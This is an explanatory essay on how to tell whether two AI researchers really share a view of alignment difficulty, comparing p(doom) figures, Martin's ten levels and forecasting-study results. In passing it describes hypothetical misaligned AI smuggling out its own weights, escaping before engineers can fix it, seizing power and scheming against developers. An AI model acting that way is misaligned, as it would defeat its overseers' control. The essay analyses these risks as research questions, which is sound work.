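# How to judge whether two AI researchers share a view of how hard alignment is

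## What the comparison is meant to show

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about how hard this is. They also disagree about what to fear most from AI. Some worry mainly about systems that pursue unintended goals, and others about people who use obedient systems to do harm. The first disagreement could explain the second, since anyone who thinks alignment is very hard has an obvious reason to fear misaligned systems. Writers who reject that explanation sometimes point to two researchers who, they say, agree about the difficulty but rank the dangers differently. This comparison supports their case only if the two researchers really do agree, which can be hard to establish from their published work.

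### The terms

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. An aligned system may still fail through incompetence. They also separate the technical question of how to give a system certain goals from the ethical question of which goals it should have. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator therefore counts as aligned in this sense, and the contrast between misalignment and misuse depends on this.

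Researchers define misalignment differently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written at Google DeepMind, apply the word to cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Their example is a system that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, although the system knows they are wrong. They add in a footnote that this covers only some of the concerns that other authors have placed under alignment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define misalignment more widely, as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system that does exactly what its developer wants, but violates a norm that everybody else holds, could count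 as misaligned under the wide definition but not the narrow one. Two researchers could therefore know all the same facts about the system and still disagree about whether it is misaligned.

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI systems that do what they are told, as when a hacker uses one to attack critical infrastructure. Shah and colleagues add that the user acts against the developer's intent, which excludes harm caused by the developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat that excluded case as central. They argue that whoever controls an AI able to dominate humanity could use it to take power, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power. Some scenarios involve both misuse and misalignment, such as one Shah and colleagues mention in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make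 up the model.

People most often fear that misalignment will lead to takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values end up governing the world, whether or not people die. The usual reason for expecting takeover is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather them.

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to a very bad outcome from AI. It is not a well-defined quantity, although the notation suggests one. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants people to drop the term, partly because it can refer to many different things. He notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the indefinite future, and that many people also include nuclear war and climate change in their estimates.

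A risk ranking is a person's ordering of the sources of AI catastrophe by likelihood, severity, or priority for further work, and these three orders may differ. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so someone who thinks misuse is more likely but takeover would be worse might rank either first. Priority also depends on factors such as how many people already work on a problem and how much one more would help. Rankings can also use different categories. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they count loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Shah and colleagues sort them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Someone who ranks malfunctions first in the former scheme would not necessarily rank misalignment first in the latter.

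### The argument from a pair of researchers

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) explains why a researcher's belief about alignment difficulty could be expected to settle how they rank misuse against misalignment. It defines alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to guide an AI system's behaviour, objectives and decisions well enough to deal with the risks of unaligned AI. The argument assumes that somebody will build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society at large. Martin holds that the danger of people misusing aligned AI does not depend on how hard it was to align, while the danger from misaligned AI does. Misuse is therefore a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is, and if alignment is easy, Martin would move resources towards misuse, economic effects and geopolitics.

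Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a reason to think that easier alignment also makes misuse more likely in absolute terms. An operator cannot carry out a plan through an AI that will not follow it, so a misuse catastrophe seems to require a system that is at least sufficiently aligned. The danger from an aligned system may also depend more on the difficulty of alignment than Martin supposes, because if alignment turns out to be expensive, fewer groups will own an aligned system to misuse. That would also mean less misuse where alignment is hard.

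Martin's claim is comparative. It tells us which way the balance moves as alignment gets easier, with everything else held still, and leaves open where the balance lies for any particular person. It is a short slide from there to a much stronger claim, that once we know how hard someone thinks alignment is, we know which risk that person ranks first. The case comparison is an attack on this stronger claim. It runs as follows:

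1. A and B hold the same belief about how hard alignment is.
2. A ranks misalignment above misuse, and B ranks misuse above misalignment.
3. Therefore a belief about difficulty does not fix the ranking by itself.

If a belief about how hard alignment is determined the ranking, people with the same belief would always have the same ranking, and a pair like A and B could not exist. One genuine pair is enough to refute that claim, since it allows no exceptions. The pair is consistent with Martin's own claim, because two people can have different rankings even if each would worry more about misuse on learning that alignment was easier than expected.

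The conclusion is quite plausible even without an example pair. Suppose A and B give the same chance that powerful AI ends up misaligned. They may still disagree about what a misaligned system would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's objection that extreme amounts of power do not generally serve a goal better than moderate amounts, so an AI pursuing its goals would have no general reason to seize everything. They reply that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space, and that extreme power would help with many of these. They also consider whether an advanced AI might run on a jumble of competing habits learned in training rather than single-mindedly maximise anything. They answer that such a system could still plan and could still learn that power is useful. A might accept these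 replies while B accepts the objections. Or A and B might disagree about how many people would abuse an obedient and very powerful AI, and whether governments could stop them. Any of these differences could lead A and B to opposite rankings without either being inconsistent.

A case comparison goes beyond this possibility by using two actual people as evidence. That evidence depends on the first premise, that A and B agree about how hard alignment is. If B in fact thinks alignment is much easier than A does, they differ about both the difficulty and the ranking, as someone who thinks that difficulty settles the ranking would have predicted. The argument is still valid, since its conclusion follows from its premises, but with a false premise it gives no reason to believe the conclusion.

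The second premise can also fail if A ranks dangers by severity and B ranks them by likelihood, or if they categorize the dangers differently. Dates matter to both premises. A's view from 2022 is a poor comparison for B's current view unless A's view hasn't changed.

There is some reason to be suspicious of a claimed pair. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI and found that their beliefs clustered. Those who thought talk of catastrophic risk was overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn them off if they behave badly. A second cluster combined the expectation that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.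 Field did not ask anyone to rank misuse against misalignment, and only about one in ten of the people he invited replied, so we can't tell from the survey how rare a genuine pair is. But when two beliefs tend to occur together, it is worth checking whether a person who seems to hold only one of them is a real exception or has been misunderstood.

### Two ways to misjudge a pair

One error is to miss a difference and conclude that two researchers agree. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each tell an interviewer that alignment is "hard but solvable", and a reader records that they agree. But Ana means that several decades of work might be enough, while Ben means that today's methods need a few more years of polish.

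The opposite error is to conclude that two people disagree when they have only used different words or assumed different conditions. In another invented example, Carla gives a p(doom) of 40%, assuming that governments do nothing about AI, and Dev gives 10%, assuming strict international regulation. If they shared either assumption, they would give the same number, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that Carla thinks alignment is harder.

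Readers of King's essay noticed several ways to make the second error. One, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy, complained that p(doom) is not conditioned on what we do about AI risk, although it might be far lower under an effective global regime than if we do nothing. Another described people who think that current language models will not lead to human-level AI, but that human-level AI will probably be hard to align when it comes. Such a person may give a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030. If the 2030 figure is compared with the high figure of someone who expects human-level AI within five years, the two people can seem to disagree widely about alignment when they differ about dates.

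The two errors can also occur in one conversation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of King's post imagined Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is about 5%. By "doom", Alice means that humanity loses control of its future. Bob means that AI kills everyone, and he would put the probability of losing control at 95%. Almost all of the 85-point gap therefore comes from their different definitions. But they also disagree about whether losing control is acceptable in exchange for having AI, which Bob thinks it is and Alice does not. A reader who accounted for the definitions and stopped on finding that the probabilities nearly matched would miss this disagreement. The matching probabilities also don't show that Alice and Bob agree about alignment, since they could have reached them for different reasons.

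In a case comparison, missing a disagreement is worse than missing an agreement. Someone who wrongly concludes that Carla and Dev disagree loses a possible example and can look for another, but someone who wrongly concludes that Ana and Ben agree has an example that appears to prove something and does not. Whoever proposes the pair also wants them to agree, so that person should be the one to check. Until then, shared vocabulary is weak evidence of agreement. A third of Field's respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so a machine learning expert and a safety researcher who both say that alignment is hard may have different problems in mind.

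### The evidence, and the order in which to use it

The cleanest check would be to put one carefully worded question to both people on the same day. Where nobody has done so, we have to work from what they have said and done for other purposes, and it bears on the belief with very unequal directness:

- A p(doom) figure bears on it only indirectly, because the total also depends on whether anyone builds such AI, what a misaligned system would do, and which other disasters the person counts.
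- Component estimates, the separate probabilities behind a total, are the most direct evidence when one of them is the chance that powerful systems end up misaligned.
- Statements in words may be squarely about difficulty, but "hard" has no agreed scale.
- A research agenda is indirect evidence, since people choose projects for their skills, their funding and the neglect of a topic as well as for their view of the problem.
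- A job at an AI laboratory is the weakest, because people with very different views of alignment can have reasons to take the same post.

We first need to settle which belief about difficulty the two researchers are supposed to share, and for what kind of system, what amount of safety work and what standard of success. A good candidate is the probability that powerful AI systems end up misaligned, given that companies build them and make the safety effort that the researcher expects. We then adjust the two p(doom) figures to the same outcome, conditions and time frame, compare them, and compare the estimates behind each one. The researchers' statements in words can fill gaps that the numbers leave, or show that we have misread a number. Their agendas and jobs come next and count for less. We can decide whether the two views are close enough to count as one only after these comparisons. Finally,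 we return to the ranking of the risks and ask whether the remaining gap in difficulty, even if it looks small, would be enough on its own to reverse the order.

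## Choosing the belief about difficulty to compare

"Alignment is hard" can mean at least four things, and two researchers may agree about one of them while disagreeing about another:

- Developers would need advanced techniques to align a powerful system, perhaps techniques that nobody has invented.
- An aligned system takes much more work or money to build than an equally capable system that need not be aligned.
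- Powerful AI would probably end up misaligned if nobody tried to prevent it.
- Powerful AI will probably end up misaligned despite the effort that people are in fact going to make.

Suppose a well-known procedure reliably aligns a system and adds a tenth to the cost of building it. Alignment is then technically easy and fairly cheap. But rival companies in a race might all skip the procedure to save time, and their systems would be misaligned. Someone who expected this could honestly tell one interviewer that alignment is easy and another that we will probably fail at it. Difficulty can also mean how much harder it is to build an aligned system than an unaligned one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this comparison in a report on power-seeking AI, and it also appears in a *Summary* of that report. It can differ from the other meanings too, because an aligned superintelligence might be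 enormously hard to build only because any superintelligence is, with alignment adding little to the work.

### Olah's graph

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, posted a graph of how hard alignment might be. Its horizontal axis runs from trivial through steam engine, Apollo, and P vs. NP to impossible. (P vs. NP is the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) A person's view is drawn as a curve that is higher over the difficulties they think are more likely. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, placed himself close to the graph's "Anthropic" curve in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025).

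A few months before Olah's post, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described a similar spectrum for "advanced AI systems", from very easy to impossible. In its optimistic scenarios, the techniques available at the time are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, and avoiding it takes substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. The measure of difficulty changes across these scenarios, from which techniques are enough, to how much work success takes, to whether any amount of work could succeed.

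Olah's labels have the same trouble. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) tries to estimate the work behind them in person-years, using figures that its author asked an AI model to research. By these estimates, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, spread over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about three and a half million. Mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P vs. NP, and the author guesses that a solution will take between 6,000 and 60,000 in all. P vs. NP is to the right of Apollo on the graph, yet it would need less than a fiftieth of the work. The author concludes that past Apollo the axis measures how far a problem depends on a conceptual breakthrough, which more money and staff cannot readily produce. The estimates are very rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than fifty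 for the labels to be in order of work.

"Steam engine" is ambiguous even without the numbers. It could cover the work of inventing the engine or only the work of stopping it from exploding, and the author chose to count only the safety work. Another reader might take the label to mean a problem that engineers solve by trial and error, however much work that takes. The author says alignment looks harder than steam-engine safety and probably easier than Apollo, with perhaps 10% to 20% of the work done. That estimate is about the amount of work, so someone who chose the same place on the graph because they expect trial and error to succeed would be agreeing with a different claim.

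### Martin's ten levels

Martin took up Olah's idea in July 2023 and replaced the historical comparisons with techniques. Each level on his scale is defined by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI. The table describes the levels in plainer words than his.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, so long as nobody gives the system a plainly bad goal |
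| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate the system's behaviour, and training favours what they rate highly |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: an AI adds feedback of its own, to cover cases that human ratings miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI help that lets people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with better methods, which aligned AIs help to discover |
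| 6 | Oversight that also examines the system's internal processes for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise from their training |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the method behind today's systems |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible in principle |

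The scale has two breaks. Up to level 3, developers can align a system by rewarding good behaviour. From level 4 on, Martin assumes that a system which understands its own situation and earns perfect ratings has probably learned to predict what its human raters want to see rather than the goal they had in mind, so its good behaviour is poor evidence that it is aligned. The second break comes after level 7, where Martin assumes a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability after which the old alignment techniques no longer work. Until then developers can study misaligned systems and correct their mistakes, but afterwards they cannot safely experiment.

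Martin's scale puts the techniques in order without fixing the distances between them. He suspects a big jump between levels 5 and 6 and another between 7 and 8, and he presents the whole ordering as his own attempt. Two researchers who choose adjacent levels may therefore hold similar or very different views. If they choose levels 7 and 8, they disagree on an important question, whether anyone will be able to learn from failures.

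The level also depends on the system. In 2023 Martin thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, plausibly needed something between levels 2 and 3, and that a somewhat better successor might need level 5. His scale is about transformative AI, but that still allows two standards of success. A technique might have to keep working however intelligent the system becomes, or it might only have to work on systems powerful enough to reduce the danger from other AI, for instance by improving computer security or doing alignment research. Martin cites the alignment researcher Jan Leike and his co-authors, who think that nobody knows a technique that meets the stricter standard, and that we will not need one if we can align a system that automates alignment research. Someone who applies the stricter standard could agree with every technical claim Leike makes and still call the problem unsolved.

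*How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), the follow-up to Martin's post, proposes that three things determine the level: the design of the AI system, the tasks it must perform to reduce the overall risk, and the amount and complexity of feedback needed in training before it performs them as intended. For example, Constitutional AI might be enough for a language model but fail for an equally capable system that learned mainly by trial and error.

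Stephen McAleese, another writer on alignment, proposed plotting the difficulty of the tasks and the complexity of the feedback on separate axes. The follow-up keeps them on one scale, on the ground that people's views about the two are correlated. Those who think alignment is hard worry more about other people's unaligned systems, so they also think we need a more powerful AI to defend against them. This is probably true of most researchers, so one scale may be enough to describe the field. It is safer to keep the axes separate when comparing two researchers, because the aim is to find exceptions, and a researcher with an unusual ranking of the risks may well have an unusual combination of views about tasks and feedback.

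The follow-up also plots four example views as curves over the ten levels. One peaks at the easy levels but leaves some probability on very hard ones, and the authors think it is typical of what many AI laboratories say. Another, held by some alignment researchers, has two separate peaks. An average would hide much of what these curves show. In an invented example, Eve is certain that level 5 is right, and Frank gives equal chances to level 1 and level 9. Both views average 5. If developers will be able to handle every level up to 6 but none above it, Eve expects them to succeed, while Frank gives them an even chance.

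### Technical difficulty and competence

A footnote in Martin's post explains that the scale measures the difficulty of technical alignment, not the difficulty of surviving AI altogether. Carlsmith develops the distinction in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He calls the technical side the problem profile, which consists of facts set by nature, such as which kinds of training lead an AI to scheme against its developers. The competence profile is how our civilisation responds, including how well developers learn to make systems safe, how accurately they judge the danger, and whether they hold back from building what they cannot yet make safe. Whether we fail depends on both profiles, so a person can be pessimistic because of either.

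Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected AI to kill us, and many people inferred that he must think the technical problem extraordinarily hard. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he called this "flatly false". He saw alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, which humanity has done many times. He thought it somewhat trickier than usual because we probably have to master it before we have spent much time working with generally intelligent AI. He wrote that he was pessimistic because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he did not expect most people to see the need until it was too late.

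Martin also takes the idea of the sharp left turn from Soares, who predicts in the same post that an AI's capabilities will at some point extend far beyond its training while its alignment fails to keep up. Martin places this assumption at the boundary between levels 7 and 8, which puts Soares among the people who think alignment is hardest, although Soares describes the problem as an ordinary scientific one. These positions are compatible because Martin's scale orders techniques by what they can handle, and a theory of how minds generalise might be both necessary and within the reach of a field that worked on it seriously. But a reader who had only the level or only the quotation would get a misleading idea of Soares's view.

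*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a post from around the end of 2025, accepts for the sake of argument that alignment is at the easy end of Olah's graph, and still predicts failure unless governments and AI developers start taking extinction more seriously. Hubinger had written that he does not expect us to fail in a steam-engine world. The post describes two ways we could. In one, a company aligns its most advanced model and then builds a superintelligence, on which the same techniques fail. A little tinkering would fix them, but the new system escapes before anyone can do it. In the other, the company knows how to align a superintelligence but does not take the time, because a competitor is close behind or because its chief executive wants power.

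Commenters on LessWrong objected that the escaping system does not belong in a steam-engine world. They argued that if we have to get alignment right without a chance to tinker, the problem is harder than that of the steam engine, and that a charitable reading of Olah's graph already takes this into account. They seem to be right. The follow-up to Martin's scale likewise treats having only one chance as a mark of levels 8 to 10. But their objection does not apply to the story of the company that knows what to do and rushes ahead. The only technical obstacle that story needs is the time it takes to do the work, and the author's pessimism about it is a judgement of companies and governments. The post's author gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes our extinction even if alignment is easy and the techniques carry over to superintelligence.

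### The probability d

The probability that powerful AI systems end up misaligned, given that somebody builds them with the safety effort that the person expects, combines the problem with the response to it. Call this probability *d*. Someone who is unsure how hard the technical problem is can work out *d* by taking each possible difficulty in turn:

*d* = the sum, over every possible difficulty, of (the chance that alignment is that hard) × (the chance of misalignment if it is that hard, with the expected effort)

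Carlsmith describes the overall probability of failure as a sum of the same form. In an invented example with only two possible difficulties, Gita puts the chance that alignment is hard at 30% and the chance that it is easy at 70%. She expects little effort, so she puts the chance of misalignment at 90% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy. Her *d* is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Hugo puts the chance that alignment is hard at 60%, but he expects a serious effort that would cut the chance of misalignment in the hard case to 50%. He also uses 10% for the easy case, so his *d* is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, which is also 0.34.

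Gita and Hugo disagree about the technical problem of alignment but agree about how likely misalignment is. Which of these beliefs to compare depends on the claim that the comparison is meant to refute. If somebody claims that a person's view of the technical difficulty alone determines how they rank the risks, a good counterexample needs two people with the same view of the technical problem, even if they expect quite different amounts of effort to go into it. Such pairs should not be hard to find. Soares would probably form one with anyone who shares his technical picture but trusts the field to eventually work on the hard parts.

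We learn little from refuting that claim, though, because someone who expects nobody to do the work has an obvious reason to fear misalignment more. The more interesting claim is that people rank misalignment first because they think AI is more likely to be misaligned. Testing it requires two people with the same *d*. Difficulty also affects Martin's comparison with misuse through *d*, since a hard problem that everyone expects developers to solve adds little to the danger from misaligned systems. So *d* is the belief to compare, and any separate statement about technical difficulty can be recorded beside it for reference.

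The definition has to include the effort, because the answer can change enormously with it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a 7% risk of AI takeover under the plan with the most effort behind it and a 75% risk with almost no dedicated effort. These are risks of takeover rather than values of *d*, but Ryan Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, made both estimates at the same time, and the gap between them comes from the effort they assume. A reader who saw only one figure could take him for an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which it was.

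Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the probability that AI causes human extinction at 5% to 8%, which is close to Greenblatt's lower estimate of 7%. But Dalrymple's estimate holds even if alignment research makes no further progress, whereas Greenblatt's assumes political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety. Despite the similar numbers, Dalrymple is apparently much more optimistic about the technical problem, although a small part of the difference could be that he is estimating extinction and Greenblatt is estimating takeover.

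### From d to the risk of catastrophe

A person's *d* is one of three factors in the risk they see from misaligned AI:

misalignment risk = *b* × *d* × *c*

Here *b* is the chance that somebody builds powerful AI by a given date, and *c* is the chance of catastrophe if that AI is misaligned. If Gita's *b* is 0.8 and her *c* is 0.5, her misalignment risk is 0.8 × 0.34 × 0.5, or about 14%. The formula is the usual rule for the probability that several things all happen, and it is exact as long as *d* is conditional on the AI being built and *c* is conditional on it being built and misaligned.

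How a person divides the risk between *d* and *c* depends on what they count as misaligned. If Gita counted every system that sometimes acts against its developer's intentions, she might give a *d* of 0.9 and a *c* of 0.1. If she counted only systems that would seize power given the chance, she might give 0.15 and 0.6. The product is 0.09 either way, so her view of the danger is the same, but her *d* is six times as large under the broad definition. Safety work can also lower either number. Training that gives an AI better goals lowers *d*, while restricting what a badly motivated AI can do lowers only *c*. Carlsmith counts both as safety progress, and someone who says that safety work will probably succeed may be thinking of either.

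The model treats misalignment and catastrophe as each either present or absent. Carlsmith lists several complications that such a simple picture leaves out, including degrees of rogue behaviour and how risks from different developers interact. For example, one careful company does not make the world safe if a careless one builds a similar system a year later. We also cannot tell from *d* whether a person holds a steady middling view or, like Frank, is torn between two extremes. Frank would change his mind much more than someone with a steady view if he learned that an easy technique had worked.

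The three factors are also likely to change together. A government that took the danger seriously might delay powerful AI, make developers work harder on alignment and watch the finished systems more closely, which would lower *b*, *d* and *c* at once. This does not make the product wrong for any one person at any one time, but if we estimate how a higher *d* would change Gita's risk while holding *b* and *c* fixed, the answer is only approximate. The formula does not cover misuse, which needs its own estimate.

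### A form to fill in

Before comparing two people's values of *d*, or whatever we have in place of them, we should write down four things for each person:

- **System:** the kind of AI the person is talking about, such as current models, transformative AI or superintelligence.
- **Effort:** the safety work and regulation that the person takes for granted.
- **Standard of success:** what would have to be true for the person to say that alignment had worked.
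- **Date of statement:** when the person said it, which may be well before the page that quotes it.

A researcher's standard for solving alignment is often the hardest part of the belief to identify. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith admits that it can be quite hazy. He used to have in the back of his mind an AI to which we would happily give almost any amount of power, but he now thinks this is the wrong standard to focus on. He starts instead from the goal of avoiding a bad takeover by misaligned AI. Someone who still uses the older standard will find alignment harder than he does, even if they agree about every technique.

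Filled in for three of the people above, the form looks like this.

| | Soares | Author of the steam-engine post | Dalrymple |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AI that can master fields such as physics and bioengineering | Superintelligence | AI, with no particular kind specified |
| Effort | The work the field was doing at the time | The seriousness of companies and governments at the time | No further progress on alignment |
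| Standard of success | Less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people | No extinction | No extinction |
| Date of statement | June 2022 | About December 2025 | January 2026 |

Soares's standard, given in a footnote, is far more lenient than most people would guess from his pessimism. The date of his statement, 2022, matters too. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, believed by then that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should work on enhancing human intelligence first. He may have come to think the technical problem was harder, or only lost hope that people would do the work in time. Either way, the 2022 statement is not reliable evidence of what he thought in 2024. Dates matter for Dalrymple too, because he lowered his estimate, which had been 40% to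 50%.

Some entries will stay blank, because people seldom specify all of this when they say that alignment is hard. We should not fill a blank with the other person's answer. If we know what effort Gita assumes but not what Hugo assumes, we can work out how far apart they would be under each assumption he might plausibly have made, and say they agree only if that distance is about the same under all of them.

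## Making p(doom) figures comparable

Interviewers often ask researchers for a p(doom). They hardly ever ask for *d*, the chance that powerful AI ends up misaligned. The p(doom) figures are therefore the numbers we are most likely to have. Two of them may answer quite different questions, so before comparing them we should fill in a form for each, much like the one for *d*, with five entries:

- the outcome that counts as doom, such as extinction, takeover, or a future much worse than we could have had
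- the causes that count, for instance whether the figure covers misuse as well as misalignment
- the time frame
- the effort that the figure takes for granted
- the date on which the person gave it

Where the entries differ, we try to work out how one researcher would have answered the other's question. This usually requires a second number from the same researcher, such as their probability of powerful AI by a certain year. If they have never given that number, we should record that the two figures are not comparable and look for other evidence. Guessing the number is risky because anyone who wants the two researchers to agree will tend to choose one that makes them agree.

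### Time frame

Different time frames are fairly easy to deal with if both people have also said how soon they expect powerful AI. In an invented example, Ines gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and Jonas gives 10% by 2050. Ines sounds twice as worried. But she puts the chance that somebody builds powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, while Jonas puts the chance that somebody builds it by 2050 at 45%. These are their values of *b* for the two deadlines, and dividing by them gives the risk if powerful AI exists:

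Ines: 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22

Jonas: 0.10 / 0.45 = 0.22

Both researchers think powerful AI, once built, has a 22% chance of leading to catastrophe. Their total p(doom) figures differ only because the deadlines differ.

The calculation assumes that weaker AI adds nothing to the total risk. If Ines thinks that 2 of her 20 percentage points come from weaker AI, her estimate of the risk given powerful AI is 0.18 / 0.90, or 20%. The calculation also assumes that she and Jonas mean the same thing by powerful AI, since a person with a more demanding definition will give a lower *b*, which makes the result higher.

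A catastrophe also has to happen before the deadline to count. Jonas's 10% is his probability of a catastrophe by 2050, while his 45% is his probability that somebody builds powerful AI by 2050, perhaps as late as 2049. Suppose he assigns 15 of those 45 percentage points to the last few years before 2050, and thinks a catastrophe would take longer than that to unfold. His whole 10% then comes from the other 30 points, so the risk he sees in powerful AI is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

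Using the 22% to predict Jonas's figure for 2100 assumes that the risk is the same whenever the AI arrives. He may expect AI that arrives after 2050 to be safer, because researchers will have had longer to prepare. Suppose he agrees with Ines that *b* is 90% by 2100, but gives the later systems a risk of only 10%. His figure for 2100 is then 0.45 × 0.22 + 0.45 × 0.10, or about 14.5%, compared with her 20%.

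Even when all the assumptions hold and misalignment is the only cause that Ines and Jonas counted, 22% is *d* × *c*, where *c* is the chance of catastrophe once AI is misaligned. To separate *d* from *c*, we need more detailed estimates, like those from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, who put a probability on each step of his argument.

### Outcome and time frame together

P(doom) figures often differ in the outcome they cover as well as the deadline. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, March 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. Eleven were experts worried about AI, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community.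 The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. Eight weeks later the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

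The study defines existential catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse beyond recovery, with the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and working under AI rule would not count, so someone could expect one this century and still give a very low p(doom).

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of harms from AI, namely extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median probability that any of these would happen in the next thousand years was 40% among the concerned participants and 30% among the sceptics. Most of the gap between the groups disappears on this question, but both the outcome and the time frame have changed. The participants also gave forecasts of the broader outcome for shorter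 periods, including the original deadline, which allows a comparison where only the outcome changes.

| Outcome and deadline | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the broader harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the broader harms by 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Whether the broader outcome or the longer time frame did more to close the gap depends on whether we measure the gap as a ratio or in percentage points. The concerned group's figure for existential catastrophe is about 170 times the sceptics'. Broadening the outcome reduces that ratio to less than five, and lengthening the time frame as well reduces it to 1.3, so by ratio the broader outcome accounts for most of the convergence. In percentage points, the broader outcome widens the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer time frame then narrows it to 10. Each change's share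 of the convergence might also differ if we changed the time frame first. The figures are medians of separate answers, so they need not add up. The sceptics' medians for the three successive periods sum to nearly 40%, although their median for the whole thousand years is 30%.

The two groups expect the harm at very different times. The concerned group put 35% on the years before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the eight centuries after that, while the sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. It is therefore a mistake to convert figures between time frames by assuming a constant yearly risk. At a constant rate, 35% by 2100 would become more than 99% by 3023, but the concerned group said 40%. They presumably think that most of the danger comes when AI first surpasses us, and that we will probably be all right if we survive that.

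Dividing by *b* barely changes the gap between these two groups. The concerned group gave an 88% chance that AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. The results after dividing are about 23% and 0.13%. But the sceptics don't expect such AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future until long after it arrives. Their median date for that was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. They argued that some tasks would still need people, that physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones, and that perhaps nobody would deploy the AI widely.

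One sceptic, referred to as James, would have seen the risk quite differently if the question had been about the 22nd to 24th centuries. He thought a superintelligence would take some time to become misaligned, and then a long time to kill everyone. For someone with this view, a deadline of 2100 leaves out much of the danger from AI that already exists by then. The division therefore understates how dangerous James thinks that AI is, and it could understate Jonas's view for the same reason.

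The causes behind the totals also differ between the groups. For extinction by 2100, the medians were:

| Cause of extinction | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI, on purpose | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI, by accident | 3% | 0.01% |
| People misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Excluding misuse would roughly halve the sceptics' figure for extinction but hardly change the concerned group's. The sceptics also gave a higher probability to one lesser harm, a large fall in well-being by 2100 because of misuse (4%, compared with the concerned group's 2%). Misuse seems to make up much more of what the sceptics fear, at least in this century, so the similar totals of 40% and 30% are poor evidence that typical members of the two groups share a view of alignment.

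Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement:

- how long AIs will take to far surpass people in every relevant domain
- how commonly AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how adequately society will respond to the danger

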